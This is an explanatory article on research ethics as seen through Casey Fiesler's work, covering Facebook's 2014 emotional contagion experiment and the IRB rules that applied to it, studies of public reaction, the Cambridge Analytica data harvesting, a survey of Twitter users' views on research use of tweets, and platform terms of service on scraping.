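# Casey Fiesler on research ethics: the Facebook emotional contagion experiment, Cambridge Analytica and AI experiments on Reddit

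## What happened in Facebook's emotional contagion experiment, and which research rules applied?

Casey Fiesler is an associate professor of information science at the University of Colorado Boulder who studies technology ethics, law and online communities. She has a PhD in computing from Georgia Tech and a law degree from Vanderbilt. Much of her work concerns the ethics of research on internet users, and she has commented on three controversies in that field: an experiment on the emotions of Facebook users, published in 2014; the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, over a political consultancy's use of Facebook data; and a covert test of AI-written arguments on the forum site Reddit, revealed in 2025. Similar disputes helped prompt PERVADE (Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research), a project on which she worked with colleagues at six institutions. The US National Science Foundation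 gave it $3 million, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD-Led Project Awarded $3M NSF Grant*, and the abstract in CPS-VO's *Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research* cites "national debates" over online experiments and leaked datasets. PERVADE's *The Project* says its aims included learning how people experience the reuse of their personal data and how academic and corporate regulators affect them. In the United States the main academic regulator is the institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people before it starts. In *Data is People*, a set of lecture slides from 2020, Fiesler asked what ethics is for a researcher and marked "What the IRB tells me I can do" as a wrong answer. Federal rules required very little of anyone involved in the Facebook experiment, which makes it a good test of that answer.

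### The experiment

Facebook's News Feed shows users what their friends have posted. Friends post more than anyone can read, so an algorithm chooses what to display, and Facebook continually tests changes to it. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, published in June 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Adam Kramer worked at Facebook. Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory had been his graduate student when the experiment ran.

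Emotional contagion means catching an emotion from someone else, often without noticing. Laboratory studies had found it, but their participants usually met or talked, so a good mood might have come from the pleasant conversation rather than the other person's happiness. Studies of real social networks had found that moods cluster among friends, but this could also happen because friends live through the same events. Some writers expected the opposite effect online, because other people's good news could make readers feel worse by comparison. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock wanted to know what happens when people only see more or less emotion in their friends' posts.

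The researchers ran two experiments in parallel. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a negative list. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time a user in the first group loaded the News Feed, every positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID. Facebook withheld posts but never added any, although some later summaries get this wrong. A withheld post stayed on the friend's own page and could appear in the feed on another visit, and private messages were unaffected.

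Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar proportion of posts at random. One shared control would not have worked, because 46.8% of posts contained positive words and only 22.4% contained negative ones. Dropping a tenth of the positive posts removed 4.68% of a feed, while dropping a tenth of the negative posts removed 2.24%. A user with a 90% chance of losing each positive post would miss about 42% of the feed on a typical viewing. Kramer later described the method as "very minimally deprioritizing a small percentage of content", in a statement reproduced in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on the law professor James Grimmelmann's blog, The Laboratorium. His description fits users with a 10% chance of losing each post much better than those with a 90% chance.

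The outcome was the percentage of positive and negative words in each person's own status updates during the week. About 155,000 people in each condition posted at least once, and together they wrote more than 122 million words. The software did the counting, so no researcher read the posts. Converted from percentages into words per thousand, the differences from the control groups were these:

| Posts withheld | Positive words per 1,000 | Negative words per 1,000 |
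|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 fewer | 0.4 more |
| Negative | 0.6 more | 0.7 fewer |

Users who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote, where the average was a little over fifty. Even the two largest effects were about a fiftieth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. A sample this large can pick up differences far too small to notice in a single user. The amount people wrote changed more. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer.

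Kramer and colleagues acknowledged that the effects were small but argued that they mattered at Facebook's scale, where even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. They also argued that users weren't just copying their friends' words, since withholding negative posts led people to write more positive words. That argument depends on the two crossover effects, which had the weakest statistical support of the four. The inference from words to feelings is even weaker, because the researchers didn't ask users how they felt and relied on earlier evidence that such word counts correlate with other measures of well-being. The experiment most firmly establishes that a change to the News Feed slightly altered what people typed.

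### The federal rules on research with people

The main US regulation on such research is the Common Rule, which dates from 1991. It draws on the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of ethical principles, including respect for a person's autonomy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Federal agencies substantially revised the rule in 2017 and generally required compliance from January 2019, so the older wording was in force when Facebook ran its experiment. In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) reported in September that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was drafting a proposal to loosen the rule.

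Whether a study needs review depends first on who is behind it. The Common Rule applies to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. After that come two definitions, which Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 46.102* (2014) gives in the older wording. Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains one of two things:

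- data through intervention or interaction with the person, or
- identifiable private information.

Intervention includes physical procedures, such as drawing blood, and manipulating a person's environment for research purposes. Interaction means communication or contact between investigator and subject. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or that nobody would make it public. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is. Research has human subjects if it collects data through intervention or interaction, or if it uses identifiable private information. A researcher who changes what people encounter and records their response therefore has human subjects even if the data contain no names.

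A study that meets these tests, and that no exemption covers, goes to an IRB. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the current requirements. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, reject it or require changes. Before approving a study, the board must find that risks are as low as sound design allows, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge, that subjects are chosen fairly, and that privacy is adequately protected where needed. It should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy. A board reviewing an experiment on mood would therefore weigh the risk to the people in it, but not the risk that a company might later use the findings to influence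 everyone else.

The board must also make sure that researchers obtain informed consent, which means that people agree to take part in a study after being told what it involves. Researchers have to ask beforehand, in language people can understand, and give them a real opportunity to consider the request. They must explain that the project is research, what it is for, how long it will last, what will happen, and any foreseeable risks and benefits. They must make clear that taking part is voluntary and that anyone may refuse or stop without penalty.

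Some research would be impossible on those terms, so a board may grant a waiver of consent, which removes some or all of these steps. Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* reproduces the older rule's four conditions. The study must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, the research must be impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers must give people additional pertinent information afterwards whenever appropriate. Risk is minimal when the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. The 2018 text keeps all four conditions and adds a fifth, under which researchers who want to use identifiable information must show that the study could not practicably be done without using it in identifiable form.

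The revision also exempted brief, harmless behavioral experiments on adults who agree in advance to take part. If researchers plan to deceive subjects about the nature or purpose of the study, the subjects must first agree to be misled or kept unaware. The exemption therefore does not cover experiments on people who do not know they are taking part in one.

### How the rules applied to Facebook and Cornell

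Going by the definitions alone, the Facebook experiment looks like research with human subjects. The researchers addressed a general question about human emotion and published the answer in a scientific journal. Facebook changed what users saw and measured how they responded, which almost certainly counts as manipulating their environment.

The experiment's scientific purpose mattered a good deal to whether it counted as research under the Common Rule. Technology companies run experiments all the time, and Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) mentions that Google once ran 41 of them to choose a shade of blue. People do not usually treat such tests as research under the rule, because the companies are not seeking generalizable knowledge. On this reading, Facebook could have made the same changes to the same feeds for purely internal reasons and stayed outside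 the definition, even though users would have had the same experience.

Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, because it was a private company experimenting on its own service. No federal rule required it to convene an IRB or ask for consent.

Cornell was the more difficult case because two of the three authors were there when the experiment ran. Its IRB decided that no review was necessary. The university explained that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, not the underlying data, so he was "not directly engaged in human research". Michelle Meyer, an ethicist who wrote about the case, agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell's board to review the study, according to VentureBeat's *Cornell University*.

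That conclusion depends on how much the Cornell researchers did, which the public statements leave unclear. The paper credits all three authors with designing the research, and Kramer alone with carrying it out and analyzing the data. A Cornell spokesperson told The Cornell Daily Sun (2014) that Hancock and Guillory had taken part only in initial discussions and in analyzing the results. If they helped plan the manipulation before January 2012, it is harder to see them as outsiders who received finished results.

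In emails collected by The Laboratorium, Susan Fiske, the Princeton psychologist who edited the paper for PNAS, wrote that the authors had told her their university's IRB had approved the study as a "pre-existing dataset". According to Cornell's statement, however, the board had decided that the study did not need its review. Fiske had been concerned about the ethics, but she had chaired an IRB for a decade and judged that the journal should not second-guess another one. The journal therefore relied on a review that had not taken place, since Facebook had no duty to seek outside review and Cornell's board had declined to conduct one.

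Kramer and colleagues addressed consent in a single sentence of the paper. They argued that the study complied with Facebook's Data Use Policy because software had processed the posts and no researcher had seen the text, and they counted each user's acceptance of that policy at sign-up as "informed consent for this research". This is a reasonable answer to a worry about privacy, but it does not address the intervention, since users might accept a program counting their words and still object to an experiment on their mood. Accepting a general policy when opening an account also does not resemble what the Common Rule means by informed consent. Users could not learn from the policy what this study's purpose was, how long it would last or what risks it carried, and they could not refuse to take part in an experiment they did not know about.

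A waiver would have been the more natural route, and a board might well have granted one. Fiske relayed the argument that Facebook filters feeds all the time, so the experiment fitted users' everyday experience, which is close to the definition of minimal risk. Telling people in advance that they would see fewer cheerful posts could also have changed what they wrote. The argument against a waiver is that the tiny average effect, which the researchers learned only afterwards, is little evidence of how the experiment affected a depressed user who lost most of the positive posts from a week of feeds. The paper mentions no screening for such people and no notice to users after the week was over, although Facebook could easily have sent one. An IRB is meant to consider these issues, but none did so before the experiment began.

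PNAS's policy was stricter than the law. It required IRB approval, a statement that all participants had given informed consent, and adherence to the Common Rule. In July 2014, after a public outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, attached a formal warning to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014) accepted that Facebook had been free to collect the data as it did and that the Common Rule did not stop the authors from using them. He defended the decision to publish, given what the authors had told the editors, but called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. The accompanying correction dealt only with the authors' affiliations, and PNAS did not retract the paper.

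## What did Fiesler conclude from the public reaction to the Facebook experiment?

Fiesler's main work on the Facebook experiment is a study of the public reaction, which she and two colleagues published five years after the controversy. James Grimmelmann's long list of responses from the time, The Laboratorium's *The Facebook emotional manipulation study source* (2014), includes nothing by her, but she soon joined the wider discussion. In October 2014 Tamara Peyton, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, invited researchers to a workshop on studying people online. In her announcement, *Ethics of researching with big data in online environments* (2014), Peyton cited the Facebook case without judging it. Fiesler was first author of the workshop paper, Fiesler, Young and colleagues' *Ethics for Studying Online Sociotechnical Systems in a Big Data World* (2015). Her co-authors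 included Peyton and Jeffrey Hancock, one of the Facebook experiment's three authors.

The later study is *Unexpected expectations*, by Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019). Blake Hallinan was the first author, and all three share credit for the conclusions. Fiesler had taken on the subject as part of PERVADE, whose research plan, *User Communities*, lists her as leader of the work on news coverage of research controversies and readers' comments about them.

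### What the authors did

Hallinan and colleagues wanted to know what had bothered people about the experiment, so they collected all 2,790 available comments on 20 news articles. Comments suited this question better than a survey because they come partly from people who dislike research, who are the least likely to answer surveys, and from people who don't use Facebook. They took 12 of the articles from Grimmelmann's list and found the other eight by searching news databases for June 2014. Two of the researchers then labeled the comments and grouped the labels into themes.

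The commenters had not agreed to be in a study either. The authors reasoned that people who comment on a news site are addressing strangers and want others to hear their views. They quoted comments word for word but without names, and chose ones that revealed nothing sensitive and were hard to find with a simple web search.

The study is good evidence of the range of opinion, but it can't show how common each view was. All the articles came from outlets in the United States and Britain. People who comment probably feel more strongly than those who don't, and the commenters were responding partly to how journalists had told the story. The researchers accepted this influence because the public learned of the experiment through the news. The number of comments per article ranged from 2 to 850, with a median of 42, and the article with 850 supplied about 30% of the material. The researchers also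 gave no count for each theme.

### Four kinds of reaction

Fiesler and her coauthors used the category "Living in a lab" for people who were shocked that Facebook ran experiments at all. These commenters thought of the site as a place to see friends and family, and any experiment would have upset them. "At least lab rats get paid in chow," one wrote. They rarely distinguished academic studies from product tests, and some brought up Nazi medical experiments. Many wanted to know whether they had been in the experiment but had no way to find out. Even people who defended science in general said little about how this study might be useful.

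"Manipulation anxieties" covers people who were alarmed at Facebook's power over what they saw. Many seem not to have known that software selected the posts in their News Feed, and one commenter thought the company was "supposed to be a neutral arbiter". Some feared for depressed users, and others imagined Facebook swinging elections by changing voters' moods. One commenter raised a more modest concern, that the experiment also affected people who were not subjects. If Facebook hid their important news from a friend who was a subject, the friend's silence could damage the relationship.

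The people in the "Wake up, sheeple" group were hostile to Facebook but not at all surprised. Many said they didn't use it. They saw the experiment as typical of the company, or of Silicon Valley, and blamed users for expecting anything better. One wrote "Get wise, people" after comparing Facebook to a corral baited with fake food.

The "No big deal" commenters were unsurprised too, but saw no problem. Some explained A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Others said that advertisers and newspapers had always played on people's emotions, or that a company could do as it liked with its own website. The authors note that these people found the experiment unremarkable, but had not necessarily judged it ethical.

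### Why everyone was surprised

Hallinan and colleagues used expectancy violation theory, from communication research, to explain these reactions. According to the theory, people's expectations about how others will behave toward them depend on the other person, the relationship and the setting. When someone breaks an expectation, people reconsider what they know about that person and their relationship with them. Researchers developed the theory for face-to-face conversation and later applied it to behavior on social media.

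Something similar can happen between a user and a company. A person who joined Facebook to keep up with relatives learns that it runs experiments on its users, and starts to wonder what else it does. One commenter noted that the experiment was already two years old and added, "Who knows what they're doing now." Facebook's staff knew that the company constantly tested changes to the feed, and apparently assumed that everyone else knew too. Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, admitted in *Research at Facebook*, a statement from October 2014, that the company had been "unprepared for the reaction". Commenters who had always assumed that Facebook manipulated its users were also surprised, mainly by other people's shock.

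This helps explain why such a small effect caused so much anger, since an action can violate an expectation without doing much measurable harm. But the theory gives no way to tell whether the expectation was reasonable.

### No single repair

Fiesler and her co-authors had hoped the comments would show what the public considers unethical in research on online platforms. They concluded that people disagree about what Facebook is and how it should treat them, so no single change would satisfy everyone. For example, a consent form might reassure users who hate being studied in secret, but it wouldn't help those who object to any filtering of the feed, and people who regard A/B testing as routine would see no need for one.

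They concluded that the commenters plainly disliked treating acceptance of the terms of service as consent. Asking people to opt in might be more acceptable, even if the researchers kept the study's design hidden, because people would know that they were in a study and vulnerable users could stay out. Even an opt-out would let people avoid research without leaving Facebook.

Fiesler and her coauthors offered these as possibilities, and the comments can't show how well either would work. People who volunteer for a study may differ from those who don't, which makes the results harder to generalize. An opt-out protects only people who know about it, and many of these commenters hadn't known there was any research to opt out of. It also wouldn't solve the problem of the hidden news, because Facebook could still withhold a person's posts from friends who had stayed in. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014)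 report in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* that Hancock thought opt-in was unrealistic because online experiments are so common. He preferred to tell users afterwards and give them someone to contact. That would have answered the commenters who wanted to know whether they had been in the experiment, but it would not have let them refuse.

Hallinan and colleagues also propose a broader "relational approach" to research ethics. The idea comes from qualitative research, in which investigators often get to know the people they study. An ethnographer tries to stay on good terms with a community, partly so that other researchers can work there later. The Facebook experimenters never met their subjects, but those subjects had a relationship with Facebook before and after the experiment. Research that damages this relationship can also make people less willing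 to trust researchers.

Fiesler and her coauthors therefore want researchers to find out what people expect of a platform and consider it when they design and explain a study. They doubt that IRB approval or compliance with the terms of service can substitute for this, because users rarely read the terms and, as Fiesler's earlier survey of Twitter users found, often don't know that researchers are studying them. They would also have researchers consider the expectations of nonusers, who live with a platform's effects on society and whose criticism can change what users expect.

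It is less clear what researchers should do once they know what the public expects. Fiesler and her co-authors admit that no basic set of expectations could suit both people who think all social media research is wrong and people who saw nothing wrong with this experiment. They suggest allowing for people's different relationships with a platform, and relying on informal norms as well as official policies, because norms adapt more easily to new technology. This may help researchers avoid another public outcry, but it doesn't settle whose expectations should take priority when they conflict.

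### Was the anger about consent?

In the Social Media Collective's *What does the Facebook experiment teach us?* (2014), the technology researcher danah boyd argued that most of the debate had missed the point. People were angry about big data and about companies whose power over them they could not control, not about the study itself, which simply gave them something concrete to attack. Facebook's ordinary algorithm already influenced users' emotions every week, without oversight or informed consent. boyd asked whether one bad week for some users might be worth it if the experiment led Facebook to show less negative material. But that could also mean hiding a struggling friend's posts from people who might have helped.

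Boyd had little faith in the usual remedies. Boyd thought IRBs mostly protect universities from liability and have led a generation of scholars to treat approval as the whole of ethics. Consent isn't always possible either, since a study that tests for discrimination may have to hide its purpose from its subjects. Boyd wanted companies to set up ethics boards of scholars and users, with access to every algorithm that could affect users, and to give employees a safe way to report concerns. A later essay, *Untangling research and practice* (2016), called for an approach to ethics that doesn't distinguish between corporate practice and research.

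The comments support much of this. Many people were upset to learn that the News Feed had an algorithm at all, and few discussed who had run the experiment or how. But boyd went too far in saying that the study had nothing to do with the anger. Commenters also complained about the experiment's secrecy, its lack of consent and its risk to depressed users. Hallinan and colleagues cite a 2014 survey by Stuart Schechter and Cristian Bravo-Lillo, in which people were more favorable to a version of the study that only added positive posts. That change should have made little difference if the anger had been entirely about Facebook's power.

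Michelle Meyer, the ethicist who agreed that Cornell's board had no duty to review the study, defended the experiment with some reservations. In *How an IRB Could Have Legitimately Approved the Facebook Experiment*, she argued that a board could reasonably have judged the risk minimal because Facebook constantly filters what users see, and added that advertisers and charities try to influence people's emotions every day. She did not think a board could have waived consent altogether. In her view, the researchers could have withheld their hypothesis, but they should have told users something about this particular study, let them decline and explained it to them afterwards. Hallinan and colleagues suggested something similar five years later.

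Meyer was much less sympathetic to the outrage. In July 2014 she led a group of scholars who warned in *Nature* that "vitriolic criticism" could discourage valuable research, according to IU McKinney School of Law's *Hall Center Faculty Sign on to Defense of Facebook Study* (2014). The next year, Meyer and Chabris attributed the anger to "a kind of moral illusion" in *Please, Corporations, Experiment on Us*. Meyer calls it the A/B illusion. People object when a company tests two options against each other, although they would accept either one if the company imposed it on everybody. She told Nautilus that nobody had demanded a federal investigation when Facebook launched, even though the site changed how people express themselves, with unknown effects on their mental health.

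Some of the "Living in a lab" commenters fit Meyer's description well, since they objected to any experiment and ignored what people might learn from it. The people with "manipulation anxieties" fit it less well. Many of them hadn't known about the everyday filtering and objected to that too as soon as they heard about it, so they weren't holding experiments to a stricter standard than Facebook's normal practice. Christian Sandvig, a scholar whose work on hidden algorithms Puschmann and Bozdag discuss, suggested in a comment under boyd's post that Facebook's constant manipulation of feeds may be a reason to condemn the platform rather than to excuse the experiment.

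### What public disapproval can show

Hallinan and colleagues did not conclude from the comments that the experiment was wrong. The anger is weak evidence that it did harm. Some commenters imagined mass suicide or total political control, far beyond anything the results suggested, and few considered any benefits. Hardly anyone would have complained, also, if Facebook had never published the experiment.

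The reaction is better evidence about consent. People who were astonished to learn that Facebook ran experiments cannot have knowingly agreed to be in one, whatever policy they had accepted at sign-up. This matters even if nobody's mood suffered, because people may reasonably see the violation of their consent as a harm in itself, as Scientific American's *Did Facebook's Mood Experiment Violate Research Ethics?* points out. In more recent research that Straub reports in *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, nearly 40% of users valued transparency most in social media experiments, more than chose any other factor, including the purpose of the research.

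But expectations alone can't settle the question. Meyer acknowledged a worry about her own argument on minimal risk, which is that as companies manipulate people more, manipulation becomes a normal part of life and the level of risk that counts as minimal rises. An ethics based on expectations could fail in the same way. The "Wake up, sheeple" commenters expected Facebook to treat its users badly, but that did not entitle the company to do so.

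### Facebook's internal review

In his statement, Schroepfer also said that Facebook should have considered methods other than an experiment, had more senior people review the study and explained it better. He announced new rules for research at the company. Proposals about particular groups of people or deeply personal matters, such as emotions, would go through an enhanced review, as would collaborations with academics. A panel of senior researchers and staff from the engineering, legal, privacy and policy teams would examine them. New engineers would learn about research practices in their initial training.

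Fortune's *Facebook changing research methods after controversial mood study* (2014) noted that Facebook gave no details of the enhanced review and did not say whether outsiders would audit it. The company also kept its right under the data use policy to run any experiments it saw fit. In *Facebook Announces New Research Policies* (2014), Meyer wrote that nobody could judge the panel without knowing who was on it and when it would allow research without full consent. She was most alarmed by the suggestion that Facebook might turn away from experiments, because they are the best way to establish cause and effect. Boyd had feared that the company would respond by publishing less. *Emotional Contagion*, in Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, mentions a similar concern, that companies have continued such experiments and merely stopped talking about them.

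Facebook gave a fuller account two years later. According to Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, every proposal went first to a research lead trained in ethics, who could quickly approve routine work, such as testing a button's color. Sensitive proposals went to a group of five experts, and research could start only when all five agreed that the benefits were clear and that the researchers had addressed possible downsides. The process covered product research as well as academic studies, which was partly what boyd had wanted. But all five members were Facebook employees and the company would not name them, according to the Benton Institute's summary of press reports. Hoffmann (2016), in *Facebook has a new process for discussing ethics. But is it ethical?*, objected that Facebook had described a procedure but said little about the values behind its decisions.

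According to the Benton Institute's summary, the group considered users' expectations, at least about how Facebook stored their information. Hallinan and colleagues later cited the review process as an example of a controversy leading to change. But neither Schroepfer nor Jackman said anything about asking users before an experiment or telling them afterwards.

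## What did she want changed after Cambridge Analytica, and when does using public data need consent?

Facebook's review process covered research by its own staff and their academic partners, but the next scandal began with an outsider, a university lecturer who had built an app. In March 2018 the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through the app.

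### How a personality quiz reached 50 million people

The method came from legitimate research. The psychologist Michal Kosinski and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had given Facebook users the results of a personality quiz in return for access to their profiles. In 2013 they reported that Facebook likes could reveal a person's political leanings, intelligence and sexual orientation, and warned that such predictions could threaten "well-being, freedom, or even life". The data ethicist Jacob Metcalf and Fiesler retold this history in their 2018 Slate article, *Cambridge Analytica demonstrates that Facebook needs to give researchers more access*. They wrote that Aleksandr Kogan, a lecturer in another Cambridge department, had reportedly approached the group about commercializing the work, and that Kosinski had declined.

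Kogan built a similar app, thisisyourdigitallife, for his own company, Global Science Research. The company paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to take a quiz and give the app access to their Facebook accounts. About 270,000 people used it, according to the Open Data Institute's *What does the Cambridge Analytica scandal mean for access to data?* Through Facebook's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software get data from the platform, the app collected data about these people and all their friends, except friends who had changed their default privacy settings. The first reports put the total at 50 million profiles, and Facebook later raised the estimate to as many as 87 million.

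Global Science Research had a contract with SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent company, and used the data to build a model of American users that allegedly included 5,000 pieces of information on each. This didn't require breaking into Facebook, and Conley (2018), in *After the Facebook Privacy Debacle, It's Time for Clear Steps*, traced the problem to a gap in the app platform that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had challenged since 2009. But Facebook's rules forbade app developers to pass the data on for commercial use. Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, told the *Guardian* that the app had pulled so much data that it set off Facebook's security checks. By his account, Kogan said the data was for academic use and Facebook accepted that.

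### Access in exchange for ethical practice

Metcalf and Fiesler published their article within days of the first reports and put some of the blame on Facebook. In a passage quoted by Raicu in *Harvesting the Whirlwind?*, they argued that unethical research could hurt both Facebook and its users because the company did not "proactively facilitate ethical research practices in exchange for access" to data that users had agreed to share. They proposed that platforms open their data to researchers and make ethical conduct a condition of access.

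Facebook had rules at the time but little means of enforcing them. EdSurge's *How Facebook Can Improve Privacy By Talking More With Academics* (2018) interviewed an academic who had built Facebook apps to collect the same kind of data in the same period, with a university's ethical approval and strict limits on how the data could be used. Facebook barred academics from sharing such data, and this researcher obeyed, but said "there's no way they would know if I followed those rules or not".

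Ethical approval alone would not have closed that gap, since an approved researcher can copy a file and sell it. The trade would work only if someone checked what happened to the data afterwards. Metcalf and Fiesler's consent condition would have made a more immediate difference. The quiz-takers had at least clicked to give the app access, though the article noted that most people pay little attention to such permissions. Their friends had not been asked. Without the friends' data, Kogan would have had about 270,000 profiles instead of 50 million.

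Facebook mostly chose to restrict access. On April 4, 2018, it sharply cut the data available through its API, and Instagram, which it owns, did the same. The company presented this as protection for users. Bastos and Walker (2018) pointed out in *Facebook's data lockdown is a disaster for academic researchers* that some limits dated from February, before the scandal, and that the new ones continued a trend.

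In *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, published in Internet Policy Review, the media scholar Axel Bruns objected that the restrictions shut out legitimate researchers. He thought Facebook's plan to support selected research projects was a poor substitute, because a platform that chooses which studies to support can leave out its critics and will tend to favor American researchers and well-known problems. Bruns wanted broad access for researchers, with ethics boards monitoring their work.

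Facebook did try something close to what Metcalf and Fiesler had proposed. From July 2018 it offered some datasets through Social Science One, an academic initiative funded by nonprofit foundations. Applicants needed approval from their university's IRB and had to pass a separate legal and ethical review. This made access depend on ethical practice, but only for the projects and datasets on offer.

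David Vaile, chair of the Australian Privacy Foundation, doubted that researchers deserved the benefit of the doubt. He noted in VOX-Pol's *Academics Call on Facebook to Make Data More Widely Available for Research* that an academic had been at the center of the breach, although apparently acting in a personal capacity. This is a fair objection to treating a university post as a guarantee of good conduct. It is less of a problem for Metcalf and Fiesler, who wanted platforms to ask researchers for more than a university post.

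Access has become harder since then. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Access* (2025) reports that the ability to study public discussion on platforms has steadily declined, and that tools such as CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to follow public posts, have disappeared. Many researchers instead scrape data, using software to copy material from web pages. They can do this without the platform's cooperation, and the people who wrote the posts usually don't know about it.

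### What Twitter users thought

Fiesler had already asked some of those people what they thought. In July 2016 she and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users, publishing the results in 2018. They chose Twitter because researchers used it heavily. Most tweets were public data, meaning anyone could see them without special permission, and Twitter's API made them easy to collect. US review boards usually don't treat studying such posts as human subjects research.

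The survey's main results cover 268 people who mostly used public accounts. Of these, 61.2% had not known that researchers sometimes study tweets, and 42.7% wrongly believed that researchers were not allowed to use a tweet without the user's permission. Twitter's privacy policy named universities among the organizations that might receive public tweets. And 64.9% thought that researchers *should* not be able to use tweets without permission.

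Most of them were not against research, however. If a university researcher asked to use one of their tweets, 53.4% would agree, 13.8% would refuse, and the rest said it would depend. Their answers also changed a good deal with the details of the study. The table combines those who said they would be "somewhat" or "very" uncomfortable if a study used one of their tweets in each situation.

| Situation | Uncomfortable |
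|---|---|
| Nobody told them about the study | 67% |
| The researchers told them afterwards | 50% |
| They had since deleted the tweet | 64% |
| The paper quoted it with their username | 56% |
| The paper quoted it anonymously | 26% |
| The study used only a few dozen tweets | 47% |
| The study used millions of tweets | 21% |
| A researcher read the tweet | 37% |
| Only a computer analyzed it | 17% |

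Telling people afterwards, which Jeffrey Hancock preferred after the Facebook experiment, helped somewhat, but half were still uncomfortable. Quoting a tweet without the username helped more, although Fiesler and Proferes warned that this protects people less than they may think, because anyone can search for the words. Age, gender, education and time spent on Twitter had no statistically significant relationship with how people felt about the use of their tweets.

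The respondents were paid workers on Mechanical Turk, nearly all of them in the United States, so the percentages may not hold for Twitter users in general. People who do surveys for money may be unusually relaxed about research. A further 100 respondents who mainly used protected accounts, visible only to approved followers, were less favorable on every question. But the survey may have made the practice sound worse by telling people, before asking how they felt, that users "are never told" in most such studies. The differences between situations are therefore more informative than any single percentage.

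Fiesler and Proferes recommended asking permission to use tweets where there is a reasonable way to do it, but did not conclude that every study needs formal consent. Where asking isn't practical, they suggested that researchers consider telling users afterwards or offering to remove their tweets. They also said researchers should avoid deleted tweets unless there is a strong reason to use them, and should not quote tweets word for word without a reason. They opposed platforms blocking research on public data, which they thought would be as bad as using the data without considering ethics. Facebook introduced its restrictions only weeks after the paper appeared.

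### What 116 sites allowed

Researchers who scrape a site may also break its terms of service, the contract users accept to use it. Some scholars regard this as unethical in itself. In *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers* (2020), Fiesler, Beard and Keegan looked at what these contracts prohibit. They started from Wikipedia's list of 165 social networking sites and kept the 116 that were still running, had terms of service and appeared in at least one research paper. They read the terms as they stood in November 2017. The method left out some important sites, including Reddit, and many of the terms have probably changed since.

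Of the 116 sites, 91 had some rule about collecting data. The rules fell into four overlapping groups:

- 63 sites banned automated collection.
- 47 had broad bans that did not mention a method.
- 24 required permission from the site or its users.
- 14 banned collection by hand, which in some cases could include copying and pasting.

The bans on manual copying suggest that some companies wanted to keep the data to themselves, since a person copying a few profiles puts no strain on a server.

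The rules were also vague. Many listed "robots", "spiders" and "scrapers" without explaining how these differed. Only four sites had specific rules about the purpose of the collection, and none made an exception for academic research. A researcher tracking an epidemic would usually face the same ban as a company building a marketing list. Thirty-two sites specifically mentioned personal information, but often didn't define it clearly.

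Fiesler and colleagues argue that a decision based only on the terms of service wrongly assumes that breaking the terms is always wrong and that nothing else could make the collection wrong. Against the first assumption, they imagine a platform that allows research only if the findings are favorable to it. Researchers may also need to break a site's terms to test whether its algorithms discriminate. The ACLU had sued over this on behalf of researchers including Christian Sandvig, who feared prosecution under the main US anti-hacking law. The court ruled in March 2020 that such research did not violate that law. In a message to other internet researchers, *TOS & data scraping ethics*, Fiesler noted that the ruling had arrived just as she was finishing the paper.

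Their main example against the second assumption is Samaritans Radar, an app that watched people's public tweets for signs of suicidal feelings and alerted their friends. Its creators told critics that the tweets were public and that the app followed Twitter's rules. But the people it monitored had not consented, and the project closed after public pressure over its flaws and the ways people could misuse it.

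In the paper, Fiesler and her coauthors also write that earlier researchers had collected data nearly identical to Cambridge Analytica's with consent, and that the outcry was as much about what the firm did with the data as about how it got them. A platform's terms can't settle whether collecting or using data this way is ethical, partly because they protect the platform rather than the people who wrote the posts. Some ethicists reply that terms of service at least establish what users can reasonably expect. That argument would be more persuasive if users read the terms, which averaged 5,520 words in the paper's sample.

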